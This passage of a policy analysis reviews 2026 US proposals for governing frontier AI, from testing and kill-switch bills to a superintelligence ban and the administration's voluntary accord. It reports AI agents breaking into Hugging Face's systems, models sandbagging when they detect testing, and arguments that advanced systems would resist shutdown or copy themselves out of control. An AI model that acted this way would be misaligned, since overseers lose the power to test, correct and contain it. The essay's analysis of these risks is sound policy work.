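ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed model so far. If a company connected a model to many more of its systems, so that R rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score would rise ninefold. The company would then have to add safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or slower deployment, even though the model had not changed. A regulator that approved the model only once, before release, would miss this change. Mehta proposes the scheme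 as a voluntary pilot for models that developers use internally, and its scores are estimates, so a regulator could draw on the design but would have no evidence yet that it works.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system, even as open source, without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

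The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its red teams (testers who attack a system to find its faults) would have to use methods that match or exceed those expected of real attackers, and some of the work would be classified. They would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes escaping control, deceiving its operators and endangering critical infrastructure. The developer would then receive a formal report.

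Compulsory access is the most valuable part of this. Mehta notes that outside evaluators often get less access than a company's own testers, and proposes counting an hour of testing with full access, including the model's weights, as 1.0 and an hour through the public interface as 0.2. At those rates, which Mehta calls placeholders, 100 hours with full access count as much as 500 through the public interface.

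The bill does not require a model to pass any test before release, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the scheme as "pre-market approvals". A developer that had joined the programme and supplied everything the secretary of energy asked for could release a model that had done badly in every test. The secretary might be able to delay a release by making further requests, because a developer that has not yet met a request is arguably not in compliance. The bill sets no time limit on testing. It also has no appeal clause, so a company would have to contest a fine or rely on the general law that lets courts review final decisions by federal agencies.

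The bill's definitions would be too broad if a later Congress made the tests a condition of release. "Loss of control" covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which describes many ordinary software faults. An adverse incident can also be a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". These definitions do little harm in a programme that collects data, but they would let officials refuse the release of almost any system if approval depended on them.

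The plan includes a later law of that kind. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, but the text would only let it propose them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* wrongly claimed that the department could itself nationalise a company's technology if it thought harmful events probable enough, and argued that this would deter people from advancing the field.

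Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) made a better criticism. It noted that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but said that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice and would surely grow into more. Hawley has called the bill "pretty modest" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026), and he is right about the powers it grants now. By September 2026 the bill had still not had a vote, and Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for one, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

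### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has twice proposed compulsory testing. His Secure AI Act of July 2026 would give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so it would cover a dangerous model that had needed little computation. A board based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the evaluations that decide which models count. After a warning and seven days to comply, a developer that still withheld access could be liable for $100,000 a day or more.

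King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) pointed out that the NSA could do little with its findings. The agency would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and the company could release the model without acting on it. The law firm also found nothing in the bill about disputed results or tests that take longer than 21 days.

In September Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). The bill would create a safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them to the public. Schatz told Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*) that the companies pioneering the technology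 should not be regulating themselves. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Warner has also criticised the voluntary reviews that the Trump administration already carries out before some releases. In August he and four colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Even an opponent of licensing might accept this as a reason for a statute, because if officials are going to influence releases anyway, companies are better off with a published standard and a right of appeal. Warner's July bill would have given them published evaluations but no way to dispute the results.

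### The Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks and the duty of care

The proposal that came closest to government approval has no published text. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced an AI bill in 2023 and began to revise it with Cruz in 2026. Their talks centred on a duty of care, the obligation in negligence law to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Courts normally apply this duty after an accident, but according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions at any time and send government auditors to test the products.

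Sources told Reuters that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it judged unsafe (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

Much would depend on who has to prove what in that court. If the secretary must show that a model is unsafe, the company will win whenever the evidence is unclear, which at present may be most of the time. If the company must show that the model is safe, the same unclear evidence will keep the model off the market, and the approval requirement will work as a ban. A duty of care is a middle option, because a company can prove it took certain precautions even when nobody can prove its model is safe.

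The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "reasonable", which the negotiators had not publicly defined. Companies will probably point to what their competitors do. American courts need not accept this. In a well-known 1932 case about tugboats that had put to sea without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. A judge could understand the use of a radio, but would need expert help or a written standard to decide whether a developer should have run one more test for deception.

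The scope may also be narrow. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", and a law limited to those would not cover a cyberattack such as the one on Hugging Face in July.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Trump then suggested that existing powers were sufficient, and senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The election has weakened two of the three negotiators because, in January, Thune will lose control of the Senate's timetable and Cruz will lose his position as committee chair.

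Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on that committee, could become its chair. Under her framework of 7 October, NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that a developer meets them before it releases a model. Her plan is the closest of all these to aviation regulation, because a public body would set the requirements for a safe design before anyone inspected one.

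### Switching off a running system

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to maintain the ability to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

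This evidence is easier to judge than any forecast, because officials only have to establish that an incident has happened and which system caused it. But the order comes after the harm has begun, and an emergency leaves no time for a full appeal before the order takes effect. The FRONTIER Act addresses the lack of a prior appeal by making its first order provisional and giving the company a prompt hearing. A kill-switch law would need something similar.

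Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, plans a broader measure. As Crowell & Moring describe it, his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who deployed an unauthorised system or disabled its safeguards could face criminal penalties, which would give engineers a strong reason to refuse reckless instructions. However, a public body would have to grant authorisations, and it would need a test for recursive self-improvement. Developers already use their models to write much of the code for the next ones, so it is unclear where the prohibition would start.

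| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Furthest power | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of energy | Department's own tests, with code and weights | Bar release by a developer that does not take part | None specified |
| Secure AI Act | NSA tests; attorney general enforces | NSA tests over 21 days | Fines for withholding access | No process for disputed results |
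| Warner-Schatz-Kim bill | Board under the Commerce Department | Models shared before release | Review before release | None reported |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | Commerce secretary | Company's proof of care; government audits | Block release | Federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A catastrophic incident | Shut down a running system | None reported |
| Khanna's plan | Not announced | Capacity for recursive self-improvement | Prohibition and criminal penalties | None reported |

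### What a test can show

If a regulator runs 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use and a model behaves well in all of them, the regulator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about one case in a thousand, since a worse model would probably have failed at least once. In general, *n* clean tests support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate of misbehaviour. A limit of one in a million would require three million clean tests, and a popular model may handle that many requests in a day.

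The tests may not resemble real use either. Mehta cites research in which frontier models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind add nothing when a model does this. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, thinks testing before release is important but not enough, and would add reporting of harmful events after release.

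Supporters of approval can accept all this and still argue for it, because a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a pathogen, they have found a danger, even if other tests missed something. A regulator could therefore refuse the models that fail without certifying that the others are safe. This is much less than the FDA promises patients, and the public might mistake it for the same thing, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047.

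Even a perfect test at release would have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. Mehta observes that companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them, and that these uses are among the least governed. The Risk Evaluation Act partly addresses this problem. A developer must take part in testing once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could ask for the weights early. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, and the department could not forbid a developer to use its own model. Although the FRONTIER Act is built around disclosure, its suspension power covers internal use, so on this point it goes further than the Risk Evaluation Act, the best-known testing bill. To close the gap, a licensing law would have to require permission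 for training or internal use, which is far more intrusive than a check before sale.

### Incumbents and staff

A licence costs about the same to obtain whether the applicant is large or small, so it is a greater burden on small newcomers. Companies that already hold licences may even lobby for stricter conditions to keep competitors out. Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 gave people reason to suspect OpenAI of this motive. OpenAI now asks for a federal disclosure law instead, which doesn't fit that suspicion well. The groups that signed the September letter also include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which have no AI models to protect from competition.

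Supporters also reply that a firm able to pay for a training run above 10^26 operations can also pay for a few weeks of testing. That is true today, but computation tends to get cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller firms. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A threshold this hard to change could end up protecting the large companies after all.

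The shortage of staff is the more immediate problem. Mehta notes that CAISI, the government's testing office, cannot compel incident reports or enforce anything, and the Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy a new programme with no new money. An understaffed regulator can delay every company or let companies do its work themselves, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Congress can partly remedy this with money. ArcaMax reported that the June draft of the House package would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, and higher pay for technical experts. By comparison with that $300 million, a single company must have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The regulator can spend far less than the companies because testing a model costs much less than building one, and the Department of Energy already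 has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. But it needs enough good people to notice when a company's evidence is weak, and the companies are competing to hire them.

### Weights that have already left

A shutdown order works well on a model that runs only on servers its developer controls, since the company can stop answering requests. If the company has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, other people can run copies on their own machines, and an order to the developer doesn't affect those copies. The government could tell cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would make it harder to use on a large scale, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware could still run it.

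Supporters of approval argue that if nobody can recall a published model, the only effective time to intervene is before publication. The Risk Evaluation Act applies the same condition to open and closed releases, although a mistaken decision is permanent only for an open model. A law that accounted for this would set a higher bar for publishing weights. Legislators would also have to weigh what the public would lose, since published models let outside researchers examine a system without its maker's permission.

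Suddenly shutting down a closed model could hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger, because hospitals or banks may have come to rely on it. The Kill Switch Act would let the government restrict a model as well as shut it down, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Officials could therefore try to disable only the dangerous function. But they would have to act before the system had copied itself to machines outside the company's control, and a power that begins only after a catastrophic incident may come too late.

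## The case for a pause and a ban on superintelligence

A regulator that licenses AI models needs a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and nobody has such a test for superintelligence. Supporters of a ban conclude that the government should forbid anyone to build it until somebody can show how to control it. Many would also pause work on the most advanced models of the kind built today.

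Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told reporters that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make their products even more advanced if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Most company heads admit only that they might lose control, but the argument also holds for that weaker admission because it concerns the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to do something that might kill everyone should first show that it won't, and a developer who says "we may lose control" concedes that it cannot yet show this.

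### Why supporters think regulation would not be enough

The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a model until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Nobody can yet inspect the finished model to determine its aims, so harmful ones might become apparent only in new circumstances, such as when the system no longer needed people. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if nobody can switch it off, so one far more capable than people could be expected to resist correction, and to succeed. Engineers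 could not learn from the first serious failure, as they normally do, because it would kill everyone.

Critics think the failure would probably come with warning, because weaker systems fail first, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and people can study what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that correcting a system too weak to resist teaches engineers little about correcting one that could. Neither side can settle this by experiment until such a system exists. Still, most people would want a ban even if they put the chance of disaster at one in ten, far below MIRI's near-certainty.

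The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), Sanders's office quotes signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The demand for public support goes beyond safety, because people might reject even a controllable superintelligence over its effect on their jobs or the power it would give its owners.

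Some employees of the leading laboratories endorsed Sanders's September 2026 bill, for different reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Cerón Uribe's uncertainty is enough to support the argument about the burden of proof, while Scholz's forecast is closer to MIRI's. Both went further than the signers of the July open letter, who asked only for the means to slow down.

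### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would impose a permanent ban and a temporary pause, and create a new cabinet department.

The prohibition covers building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system counts as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could make and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would have included AGI.

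A further ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign that the department should watch for. The difference matters because today's chatbots can already write convincing lies, so an outright ban on the ability to deceive might reach models that millions of people use.

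The House bill's pause would start immediately. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the most precise account of the bill's terms, which define an advanced system as one that took at least 10^25 operations to train.

| Act | Position during the pause |
|---|---|
| Training an advanced system | Forbidden |
| Modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system | Forbidden |
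| Deploying an advanced system that is still unreleased | Forbidden |
| Continuing to offer a released system, unchanged | Outside the pause, though the ban on precursor characteristics might apply |
| Training or releasing a system below the threshold | Outside the pause, with the same qualification |

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, and the new department's secretary would adjust it every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice the threshold amount of computation for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore stop the main work of every leading developer.

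Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and developers use it to fix models as well as improve them. Read strictly, the pause would stop a company from retraining a released model to refuse requests about pathogens, though the company could still add a filter or withdraw the model. Researchers who alter large models to study how they go wrong would also have to stop. If a pause is meant to let safety research catch up, it needs an exception for this work.

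Stan reports that the pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This goes further than the Risk Evaluation Act, because officials would see a project before training began and could refuse its release. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, explains that they could also order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled.

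Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could face the heaviest penalty, up to 20 years in prison, if they recklessly broke the law. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could be forced to dissolve through a legal action the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors' announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a bomb, though, a developer cannot fully predict what a training run will produce. Because recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, a manager could commit the crime without intending to create superintelligence.

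The bill does not quite match the argument for it, which is that nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show how to control it. The pause would end once the department had its staff and rules, even if nobody had learned anything about control, while the prohibition would last until Congress repealed it, regardless of any progress on control. Only the department's rules could make permission depend on evidence of control, and the department would still have to write them.

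### Supporting one part without the others

Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, objects to treating the pause, the department and the prohibition as one proposal. A 2023 open letter proposed only a pause. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The Statement on Superintelligence calls only for a prohibition, which would let companies keep improving less capable models. Someone who favours licensing might want only the department.

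Even campaigners who fear superintelligence may not want all three. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

The company heads want something different from Sanders's bill, although Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day he introduced it, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Under Amodei's September plan, work would continue at a slower pace agreed among developers and states. The bill would stop work on advanced systems by law and have a government department decide when and how it resumed. Sanders's complaint about easing up on the gas pedal when one should "hit the brakes" applies almost exactly to Amodei's plan.

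Earlier in the year, two company heads had set conditions for slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Hassabis said in January he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and that Amodei said in February he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Supporters of the bill can cite these statements in its favor. If each company is waiting for its rivals, a law that stops all the American companies on the same day removes much of the reason to wait, but it does not make other countries slow down.

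### The cost of waiting

A ban on superintelligence would also delay its possible benefits, and some of the people who died in the meantime might have been saved. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths, or 0.075 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, about one in 1,300. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the threshold rises to 0.75 points.

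Someone who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, and thought a year of research would remove a tenth of it, would expect a year's delay to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. That reduction justifies the delay under the first assumption about benefits but not under the second. The case for delay therefore depends most on whether the extra year would reduce the risk. The risk would not fall if nobody learned how to control such a system in that time, and it would rise if careless developers overtook careful ones.

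Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he still hopes for "medical breakthroughs". Specialised systems can deliver some of these. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train. But scientists also use the large general models, and the pause would set back that work from its first day.

### Getting out of a pause

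In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, a condition the power companies could not meet themselves. No permanent disposal site ever opened, and the ban still applied almost fifty years later. Biologists did better with a pause whose condition for restarting they could meet by their own efforts. In 1974 they suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar, in California, agreed on ways to contain the organisms, and went back to work.

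Under the Sanders-Casar bill, politicians would control whether the condition for ending the pause was met. Few agencies ever fill all their posts, and the Senate could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to confirm a secretary. A president who disliked the pause might appoint people quickly and have them issue weak rules to end it. A date on which the pause lapsed unless Congress renewed it would prevent the Senate from prolonging it this way, and minimum standards in the statute would help prevent weak rules.

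A long pause could also be followed by a sudden jump in capabilities. Chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep finding more efficient methods using models below the threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, the same computation would accomplish nine times as much after two years, and companies might then make several steps of progress at once. Supporters can answer that the department would have to approve each development plan and could hold companies to smaller steps.

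### Secret and foreign projects

The AI chips that Nvidia began selling in 2022 each perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 chips take about a month to perform 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Many firms could afford this, and one of them might hide the work among other jobs in a large data centre. Inspectors would need records of who owns the chips and what they are running. MIRI's researchers proposed a strict version of this monitoring in a 2025 draft treaty, which would require governments to monitor every cluster equivalent to more than 16 of these chips.

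However, a small secret training run would break the pause without coming near superintelligence. The leading developers have used far more than 10^25 operations without reaching superintelligence. A project that might succeed would probably need a very large data centre and a large staff, any of whom could report it. This argument weakens as methods become more efficient.

American inspectors could not enter a foreign data centre. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls, which can deny chips to foreign developers. Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control, and told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan kept his missiles until the 1987 treaty bound both sides to destroy theirs under inspection.

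Biological weapons are a better precedent for acting alone. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and an international convention followed in 1972. The United States gave up little, since its generals did not think the weapons very useful. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly enlarged its programme. The episode suggests that one country's ban can help produce a treaty, but that a treaty without inspections may not restrain a government that wants to cheat.

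Whether a national ban is worthwhile without a treaty depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If nobody could, an American system would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one. Stopping the leading projects would then delay the danger by at least the time foreign developers needed to catch up, and by longer if they had been copying American work. If a careful developer could control it, a ban on American companies alone might let someone less careful build it first. Supporters of the bill mostly believe that nobody could control it, so they lose less by acting alone than their critics suppose.

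Few other legislatures are close to joining in. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence, written by the campaign group ControlAI, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### The bill in the next Congress

Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill went to committee and will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, wants the pause, the regulation and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

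The bill is unlikely to become law. Even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need four Republican senators to close debate. President Trump would almost certainly veto it, since he has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and one of his executive orders rules out compulsory licensing before release. Overriding him would take at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and, on the latest count, as many as 31 in the House. Democrats are also divided. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose likely chair, Maria Cantwell, has her own plan for standards and audits.

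Sanders has some allies on the right. He spoke at a September conference on AI that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also attended, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that both men oppose new data centres. Voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres in November, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, a much smaller request than a ban.

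A narrower prohibition, such as the limits on recursive self-improvement that Hickenlooper and Khanna have suggested, is more likely to become law because it would not require a new department or a general pause. The same president could still veto it.

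## The case against new law aimed at AI developers

Opponents of new law can accept that AI is risky. They argue that existing law already covers harmful uses of AI, that new rules would burden small firms most, and that a country that slows its own developers will lose to one that does not. Some add that AI companies' warnings about risk serve the companies' own interests.

### Existing law and the burden of proof

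The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, set out the general argument in *Rules for Robots*. It asks lawmakers to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the possible solutions and rank them, in that order. The first step requires evidence of a market failure, meaning that people's needs go unmet although someone could meet them at an acceptable price, and a few anecdotes are not enough. Lawmakers who skip this step are doing what a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making. The institute thinks that markets usually correct mistakes faster and more precisely than governments do, because firms lose money and reputation when their products cause trouble.

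Unlike Sanders, who would make developers prove that their systems are safe, the institute would make legislators prove that there is a problem to solve. Frontier regulation could pass this test more easily than it seems, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. Economists regard harm to outsiders as a standard market failure, since neither the buyer nor the seller pays for it. The institute also accepts regulation where current law is inadequate, and expects that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions". Its complaint, made before the incidents of 2026, was about evidence.

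Libertarians also say that the law should punish whoever misuses a tool, not whoever made it. The magazine Reason applies this principle to both AI and firearms. A fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot still commits fraud, so prosecutors need no new statute. The comparison with guns is a little less helpful than it seems, because Congress passed a special law in 2005 to shield gun makers from many lawsuits over criminal misuse. Under ordinary product law, a manufacturer can sometimes be liable for a design that makes foreseeable misuse needlessly easy.

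The principle also assumes a human culprit. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, argued that laws against human misuse will not be enough once AI systems can cause catastrophic harm by themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face is an early example. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge the agents, and they would struggle to charge anyone if nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack.

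Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI agents with punishment would not help either. A system whose aims conflict with ours already expects people to switch it off, so the threat gives it no further reason to behave. Salib and Goldstein would let advanced systems own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that the systems had something to lose and could gain more from trade than from conflict. This is far more radical than a compulsory audit, and a legislator can accept their argument about threats without adopting the proposal. Opponents of new law offer a simpler answer, that Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence.

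Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms under any rule, including licensing. A $2 million compliance programme, for example, would take 4 per cent of a firm's annual revenue if it earned $50 million, but 0.04 per cent if it earned $5 billion. Sarah Montalbano, a policy analyst quoted in Reason, warned that penalties of up to $25,000 in the NO FAKES Act "would fall hardest on small developers, hobbyists, and fan communities". That bill covers digital copies of people's faces and voices, and applies well beyond frontier AI developers.

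Frontier bills have mostly met this complaint by exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does for audits. Small firms could still suffer indirectly, because many build products on frontier models and would have to wait if a rule delayed a release.

### The Trump administration's alternative

In March 2026 the administration recommended in its *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* that Congress not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing agencies would supervise AI in the fields they already know, with industry-led standards, and companies could try out new applications in "regulatory sandboxes", where regulators relax some rules for a supervised trial. States would lose the power to regulate AI development. On frontier models, the administration asked only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand what the models can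 do, and that they consult developers when planning for any concerns.

Existing agencies can regulate many uses of AI well. The FDA knows more about diagnosing cancer than a new AI department would, and it can judge a diagnostic program on its results. But a general-purpose model isn't limited to one field. Neither the FDA nor the FAA can tell a developer how to train one, or how to contain an unreleased model that is breaking into other companies' computers.

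President Trump addressed part of this gap on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order works in three stages:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
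3. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences.

Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as a basis for licensing, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

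The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so the order's tests would miss a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. The scheme is also hard for outsiders to judge. On 9 September a group of advocates complained, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), that the administration had not published the framework it uses to review models.

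The administration had considered going further. In an earlier draft, it asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Miami Herald wrote that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had confirmed the White House was studying a power to block unsafe models. OpenAI reportedly favoured the idea, while Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were said to have warned that the planned vetting would damage the economy. The Washington Times (2026) also named David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, among the reported opponents of the draft. The developers therefore disagree about government vetting, and the final order was closer to what Musk and Zuckerberg wanted.

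On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures the company fixes any problems.

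The accord names no common evaluator or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord imposes no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Trump's administration accepts early government access and outside audits, two of the main demands made by supporters of regulation, but does not accept making them mandatory. Its best argument for keeping them voluntary is that the methods are immature. Companies can revise an agreed test in a month, while Congress might take years to amend a bad one written into law. But a voluntary scheme does not bind companies that refuse to sign, and signatories can leave when the commitments become burdensome, which may be when they matter most. The accord also makes it harder to argue that audits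 would cripple the industry, since six of the industry's largest companies have agreed to them.

### Liability instead of regulation

Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, could in principle make a developer careful without any official telling it what to do. A company that expects to pay for every accident will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it should prevent.

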